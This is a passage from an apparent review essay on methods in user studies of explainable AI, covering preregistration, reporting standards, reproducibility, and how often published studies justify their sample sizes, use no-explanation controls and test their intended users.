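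Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the apartment's odd features, and that making an estimate first had drawn their attention back to those features. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a message that marked unusual apartments as possible outliers. Without the message, people with the clear model estimated about $110,000 higher than people with the black box did on each of two unusual apartments. With the message, the gap was about zero on one apartment and $50,000 on the other, and neither gap was statistically significant.

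These results fit the explanation well for the first apartment, where the gap shrank by about 2.6 standard errors. The evidence from the second apartment is weak, since the gap shrank by only about 1.4 standard errors. The researchers had also preregistered the hypothesis that the groups would differ even with the message, so they had not registered a prediction that the gap would disappear.

### What the failed predictions gain from being on record

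Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their measure and their prediction that transparent models would show a benefit before collecting data. Without that record, a reader might suspect that they had set out to discredit transparent models and had picked a measure that showed no benefit. Registration also made it harder to leave out the failed prediction or to present the successful one as the purpose of the study.

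The first registration predicted only that the groups would differ, so the claim that the researchers expected clear models to help people catch mistakes rests on their own account. The second registration provides stronger evidence because it predicted that clear models would make people worse at catching mistakes, and results from new participants confirmed this.

Another finding from the first experiment shows why unplanned results need a second test. People said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the black-box eight-feature model (p < .001). The researchers had not registered this comparison and reported it as unplanned. In the second experiment, the difference shrank from 0.23 to 0.07 standard deviations and was not significant. The first result may still be true, because the second experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting the original effect,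 but it would be unwise to rely on it.

Preregistration cannot make up for having too few items. "Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" found that people who could see a model's internals were worse at correcting its large mistakes, but the registered comparisons showed this clearly only for two apartments, both invented by the researchers and both with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people with clear models also gave estimates further from the actual sale price than people with black-box models for the one real apartment with an unusual layout. A test with many kinds of unusual apartment would show how general the problem is.

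### How many researchers preregister and keep to the plan

Preregistration is rare in HCI. Pang, Reinecke and Just (2022), in *Apéritif*, searched 2,874 papers published from 2018 to 2021 at CHI, the field's leading conference, and found 32 (1.1%) with a preregistration that readers could open. Another six linked to missing or empty pages. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues sampled CHI papers and found preregistrations in none of 118 from 2017 and 7 of 127 (6%) from 2022. These counts cover HCI in general, and the rate among studies of explanations may differ.

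HCI journals have given researchers little encouragement to be transparent. *Are You Open?* (Ballou, Warriar and Deterding, 2021) scored the journals' transparency rules out of 29, and the most common score was 0.

Pang and colleagues found 32 papers with 47 preregistrations between them, 45 of which differed from the published paper in some way. Only 3 of the 31 papers with differences disclosed all of them. Some differences were small, such as giving participants 31 to 40 trials instead of 30. In serious cases, one team planned for 120 participants but reported 50, and another described an analysis as preregistered when it wasn't. One researcher did most of the checking, and the count includes disclosed changes, so it is not a measure of misconduct.

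Psychologists also often depart from their plans. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) cites two reviews of preregistered psychology studies. One found at least one deviation in 59% of 98 studies, and the other in 93% of 27. The paper argues that a plan does not control the false-positive rate if researchers feel free to change it, even when they end up following it, because they might have changed it if the data had been different.

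That objection is correct about the 5% guarantee, which applies only to a fixed procedure. But readers who compare the registration with the paper can still see that an exclusion rule changed and ask whether the result depends on the change. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for this comparison, which could make it easier for reviewers.

Vague plans are harder to defend because they give readers little to compare with the reported study. Pang and colleagues judged only 25 of 43 analysis plans and 18 of 40 design plans clear enough to follow. One plan included a test for a significant difference but didn't name the test. The researchers propose software that prompts users with more detailed questions and generates the analysis code from the answers. Study teams can get the same effect without special software by writing the code before collecting data and testing it on simulated data.

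### Exploratory work and pilots

Some researchers worry that preregistration leaves no room for discovery. *Embracing Transparency* (2024) reports interviews with 18 early-career HCI researchers, one of whom believed that nobody could change a method after registering it. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) mentions a related fear that reviewers will penalise exploratory analyses in preregistered studies.

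Preregistration allows exploration but separates the planned tests from ideas that came from looking at the data. A new study can then test those ideas, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' second experiment did. The fear of being penalized for exploration is partly about how reviewers behave, which a better preregistration form won't change.

An open-ended study, such as one of how people explore a new tool, may have no hypothesis to register. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes a proposal for researchers to update the preregistration of such a study as they go. The updates record how their thinking developed, but they don't limit false positives.

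Researchers also need pilots to find mistakes before they commit to a plan. Before their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tried a version in which people estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction and moved on to the next apartment. People with the clear two-feature model soon learned its weights, so the estimates they made before seeing each prediction moved closer to the model's. The researchers therefore collected all the initial estimates before showing anyone the model.

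The best time to register is after the pilot, with new participants for the main study. The report should then say what the pilot changed. *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"?* (Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos, 2026) used a language model to classify 904 CHI papers that mention a pilot study, and only 22% were classified as giving detailed findings from it. That figure is rough because it relies on the model's labels. When a person checked the model's labels for where papers described their pilots, 53% to 73% were right.

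### What another team needs to repeat a study

A team that wants to repeat a study has to rebuild it from the paper and its supplements. For a study of explanations, they need the following:

| Report | Details |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Platform, dates, country, entry requirements and number of participants in each condition |
| Expertise | Qualifications, years of experience and accuracy without the model |
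| Pay | Base payment, exact bonus rule and typical time taken |
| Instructions | Full wording, training and comprehension questions, including anything participants learned about the model's accuracy |
| Screenshots | Every condition, as participants saw it |
| Items | Every item, how the researchers chose it and the order in which it appeared |
| Model and explanations | The model's output and the explanation for each item, the method's settings, and the model's accuracy on these items |
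| Exclusions | How many people left or were removed from each condition, at what stage and why |
| Data and code | One row per response, with labels for the participant and item, and the code that produces the results |

The reported model accuracy has to be for the items used in the study, because researchers often choose a sample on which the model does better or worse than usual, as Hase and Bansal did. Another team that knew only the model's usual accuracy would build a very different test from the original.

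Studies should publish individual responses as well as averages for each condition. With one row per response, other researchers can estimate how much people and items varied, try another exclusion rule, or plan the sample size of a new study.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported most of this, including screenshots of all four model conditions and the weights of both models, and published their data and code. Few HCI papers provide as much. In Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues' samples, 10% of 2022 papers with quantitative results shared their analysis code, up from 1% in 2017. Across both years, 61% of papers with human participants didn't mention whether participants were paid. Some published studies of explanations omit even the number of participants.

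### The Human Evaluation Datasheet and Evaluation Cards

Templates such as the Human Evaluation Datasheet, from language research, can remind researchers what to include. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) used the datasheet for *JUDGEBERT*, a study of whether simplified insurance contracts keep their legal meaning. They report that five native French-speaking law students judged 297 pairs of sentences, after practising on 15 other pairs and getting feedback. The students earned the university's standard hourly rate and had at most five minutes per pair. They also report that an initial pilot led them to replace an eight-level simplicity scale with a four-level one.

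Another team could follow that procedure closely and still get different scores. The students agreed little about legal meaning (Krippendorff's α = 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and two of the five often disagreed with the other three. A detailed report helps a second team work out whether a different result came from the judges or from the procedure.

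*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), is an online system that collects published benchmark results for AI models and displays them in a common format, with warnings about missing information. Its reporting framework draws on 52 papers about evaluation and has five parts: design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. Of the results it covers, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

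The two templates differ most in how they are filled in. Researchers complete the datasheet by hand, so it can record things only they know, such as how they trained the judges. Reuel and colleagues object that forms like this duplicate effort and that few people adopt them, so their system mostly gathers information that is already public. It therefore can't recover unpublished details, and it leaves pilots and advance plans to preregistration websites.

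The datasheet is the better starting point for a user study of explanations because it describes the participants and what they did. Researchers would need to add the comparison conditions, the explanation settings and the model's accuracy on the items. The cards are a useful template for collecting results across many studies once enough researchers report the same details.

### Attempts to reproduce published results

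*Reproducing* a result means running the same analysis on the same data, while *replicating* it means collecting new data. Reproduction is often difficult even when the data and code are public. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human Computer Interaction* tried to reproduce every CHI paper that had shared both, and fully reproduced 49% of them. Most papers share neither, so outsiders could reproduce a much smaller fraction of all CHI papers.

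Replications are rarer still. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues cite a review of 891 HCI studies in which only 3% attempted to replicate an earlier result. When a replication of an explanation study fails, the cause could be a change in the participants, items or model, as with the two fraud experiments with conflicting results about the risk score. The cause is easier to find if the second team repeats the original design first and then changes one part at a time.

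## How often published studies meet these standards

Most papers about explanations contain no user study. Estimates of the share that include one range from under 1% to about 20%.

### How many papers test explanations on people

The lowest estimate, from Suh and colleagues, is that 0.7% of explainable AI papers include a human evaluation. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers and preprints from the past decade with "explainable AI" or a similar term in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase that suggested testing with people, such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109, and found a human evaluation in the remaining 128. Thirteen of those 128 papers gave no number of participants.

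The highest estimate comes from a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite. Of the 300 papers it covered, all of which introduced explanation methods at leading AI conferences, one in five had tested with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. Other papers, including Rong and colleagues' survey and *The explanation dialogues* (2025), repeat the 20% figure but cite the same review, so they don't independently confirm it.

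Reviews of narrower areas cover few papers. Suh and colleagues mention one that found no user tests in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop, and another that found them in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error). Suh and colleagues don't break down their own figure by type of explanation. Rong and colleagues list eight papers with user studies of concept-based explanations, but they don't count the papers that proposed such explanations without testing them, so we can't calculate from their list how often these explanations are tested.

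### Why the estimates differ

Suh and colleagues missed many user studies. They searched for "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but didn't include "study", "participant" or "survey" among those words. An abstract that mentioned "a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched unless it also contained one of the listed phrases. They counted the 18,001 papers that didn't match as untested, without reading them.

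*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of whether saliency maps (heatmaps on images) help people perform tasks. The search covered full texts because abstracts often didn't mention the user study. In about half of the publications, the study was an addition to a paper about a new technique.

Other reviews have found more user studies than the 128. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found 220 published by July 2022. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, screened titles and abstracts from all fields for user studies and kept 1,346 papers. They then read the 274 healthcare papers in detail and found that 82 met all their criteria. As a rough estimate, if the same share of the 967 papers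 from other fields qualified, the total would be about 370, which is about 2% of the number of papers in Suh and colleagues' search.

A rate of 20% would require about 3,650 user studies, so missed studies explain only part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in the kinds of papers each review included. Nauta and colleagues counted papers that introduced an explanation method. The 18,254 papers also include ones that only use a method, for example to find out which measurements most influence a model of a chemical reaction. Suh and colleagues accept that such work may not need a user study, but they think it is a small minority of the field.

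The 0.7% figure reflects how rarely papers on explainable AI mention a human evaluation in their title or abstract, so it is a poor estimate of how many papers contain one. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the rate at only 7%. All the larger estimates also imply that most papers don't test with people.

The share of papers that test a method also differs from the share of methods that have been tested. GradCAM appears in 57% of the studies that Müller reviewed, or about 39 of them. It is one of the most tested methods in the field, but a paper that uses it without testing it still adds to the count of papers without a test.

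### Sample sizes and broad conclusions

Peters and Carman checked whether 220 user studies gave any reason for their sample size. They accepted a power analysis, a rule of thumb, the sample size of an earlier study, a limit on money or available participants, or, for interviews, a plan to stop when new ones added no new ideas. They found no reason in 194 of the studies (88.2%). Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 (88.1%) reported no power analysis.

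Some researchers may have done a power analysis without reporting it, but Peters and Carman doubt that many did, since reporting it would have strengthened their papers. Only 11 of the 220 studies were described as preliminary or exploratory, which would have been a good reason to skip the analysis.

Many sample sizes are small as well as unexplained. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies and found that 81 had fewer than 100 participants. Detecting the five-point gain in accuracy in the earlier example took about 362 people in a between-subjects study and at least 113 in a within-subjects study. That example does not apply to all 81 studies, because some were interview studies with other aims.

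Peters and Carman also examined how broadly researchers stated their conclusions. They classified 150 of the 220 papers (68.2%) as unrestricted, meaning that at least one sentence in the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion applied a finding to people or users in general, even if the authors were careful elsewhere. One example was "Explanations lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'". The restricted version would be that explanations *led participants* to view errors that way.

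The 68.2% partly reflects writing style, since many readers will understand "people prefer" as shorthand for the people in the study. The problem is clearer when researchers lack information they would need to support a general claim. Of 152 studies with only lay users, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background, which can affect how people respond to explanations. Of those 107, 84 drew unrestricted conclusions.

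Peters and Carman also argue that well-supported broad conclusions should come from larger samples, and they report no evidence that the broad conclusions in these papers do. This is their weakest result, because quantitative papers with broad conclusions did tend to have larger samples. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = .061), and it became significant when they left out papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = .027). Sample size is also a poor test of whether a general claim is justified, because a study of a thousand crowdworkers provides little evidence about radiologists.

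### Who takes part

At least 61.8% of the saliency-map studies tested laypeople, and 8.8% tested domain experts. Another 16.2% gave no information about their participants, but Müller believes they were probably laypeople too.

Few studies recruited domain experts, mostly because researchers chose everyday tasks. In 69% of the studies, the images came from general collections of everyday objects and scenes, which anyone can classify. Only eight studies used images that experts normally judge, such as medical scans, and six studies had domain experts as participants. The low share of experts therefore doesn't show that most studies tested the wrong people, but the field has much less evidence about expert work.

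A more direct measure is whether a study tested its system's intended users. Ziadeh and Knoche recorded this for studies of AI that helps people analyse data, and 8 of the 21 non-chatbot studies they list tested those users.

Healthcare researchers meet this standard more often. In Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review, 75 of the 82 studies (91%) mainly tested people with medical training, including students. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had excluded 18 studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. Including them would lower the share to 75%, which is still high.

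But researchers often can't recruit enough suitable participants. The healthcare samples averaged only 34.5 people, and about half of the quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. Only 6 of those 21 studies acknowledged the small sample as a limitation.

Reports often leave out what participants knew. In Zhang and colleagues' review, 57 of the 121 studies reported participants' knowledge of the subject and 34 reported their knowledge of AI.

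### Controls and preregistration

The figures for no-explanation controls are less certain. Müller reports in one passage that 55.9% of the studies had a condition without explanations, and in another that 47 of the 68 (69.1%) compared saliency maps with such a condition. Both figures probably overstate how common these controls are, because the review excluded studies without any comparison condition.

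Rong and colleagues don't say how many of their 97 papers had a control condition with no explanation, but their summary of results lists 49 under comparisons with no explanation. Some of these compared a transparent model with an opaque one instead, and the list may omit other papers that had a control. About half is a reasonable estimate. Studies without this control often compare several explanation methods with each other. Rong and colleagues point out that one method will always come out best in such a study, even if none of them helps.

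The missing controls matter because explanations often fail this comparison. Of the 47 saliency-map studies that made the comparison, 55% found any benefit, 70% found no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition, and 30% found some harm. Studies with mixed results count more than once. For simple classification of everyday images, Müller found benefits in only two studies, both of which used chance as the baseline.

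Some researchers choose a comparison that is too easy to beat. Suh and colleagues describe papers that asked people to choose between the new explanation and one with grammatical errors or faulty logic. They also found evaluations that only asked participants whether the model was explainable, yes or no. All of these papers are among the 128 with a human evaluation.

None of these reviews counts random or placebo explanations systematically. Müller names three studies that compared real saliency maps with randomly chosen image areas, and Rong and colleagues cite five papers with random explanations. These are examples, so they show only that at least about 4% or 5% of the reviewed studies used such explanations.

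Rong and colleagues call preregistration a common practice, but neither they, Müller, nor Peters and Carman count how many studies were preregistered. The closest available figures are for human-computer interaction as a whole, where preregistration was rare.

### The counts side by side

The table summarizes how often user studies meet each standard. The rows on pay, decision problems and preregistration come from reviews described in earlier sections.

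| Standard | Review | Studies or papers | Period | Share meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason for the sample size | Peters and Carman | 220 | 2012 to July 2022 | 11.8% |
| Reports a power analysis | Peters and Carman | 126 (quantitative) | 2012 to July 2022 | 11.9% |
| Limits conclusions to the people studied | Peters and Carman | 220 | 2012 to July 2022 | 31.8% |
| Checks lay users' technical background | Peters and Carman | 152 (lay users only) | 2012 to July 2022 | 29.6% |
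| Reports participants' domain knowledge | Zhang and colleagues | 121 | To February 2024 | 47% |
| Tests the target users | Ziadeh and Knoche | 21 (data analysis, no chatbots) | To 2025 | 38% |
| Tests people with medical training | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 (healthcare) | To May 2024 | 91% |
| Has a no-explanation control | Müller | 68 (saliency maps) | 2016 to February 2024 | 56% or 69% |
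| Has a no-explanation control | Rong and colleagues | 97 | Five years to about 2022 | About 50% |
| Has a random-explanation control | Müller | 68 (saliency maps) | 2016 to February 2024 | At least 4% |
| Reports statistical analysis of performance | Müller | 68 (saliency maps) | 2016 to February 2024 | 53% |
| Tells participants enough to find the best decision | Hullman and colleagues | 39 | Mostly 2018 to 2021 | 26% |
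| Discusses how pay may have affected results | Kaur and colleagues | 97 | To November 2023 | 12% |
| Is preregistered | Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues | 127 (all CHI topics) | 2022 | 6% |

Multiplying the shares wouldn't give the proportion of studies that meet every standard, because the shares come from different sets of studies and because a team that does a power analysis may be more likely to include a proper control. Some studies appear in more than one review, so the rows are not fully independent.

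### How far to trust the counts

Most of the reviews removed some of the weakest studies before counting. Peters and Carman excluded studies with five or fewer participants or no stated sample size, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 healthcare papers because details were missing.

The effect on the sample-size figures is probably small. In Suh and colleagues' review, about a tenth of the papers with a human evaluation didn't report the number of participants. If Peters and Carman excluded a similar proportion, and none of those studies justified its sample size, including them would lower the share of studies that justified their sample size from 11.8% to about 10.7%.

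The reviews also contain errors. Peters and Carman's appendix repeats the analysis for the 206 peer-reviewed papers and reports that 36 of them justified their sample size, which is impossible because only 26 of all 220 papers did. Another passage in the appendix implies 25 (12%), which is close to the main result. The two coders usually agreed when classifying papers separately, and they published their data, so others can check the count.

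A study can meet a standard and still be weak. A power analysis counts even if it assumes an unrealistically large effect, and a no-explanation control counts even if the study has only ten items. The share of studies that meet each standard is therefore better for finding neglected practices than for estimating how many studies are sound.

These findings may also be out of date. Peters and Carman found 6 user studies from 2018 and 84 from 2021, so the field was growing quickly when their search ended in July 2022. The saliency-map and healthcare searches ended in the first half of 2024. Researchers may have improved their practices since then, as they did with preregistration at CHI. Applying Peters and Carman's published criteria to studies from 2025 and 2026 would show whether sample-size justification has improved too.
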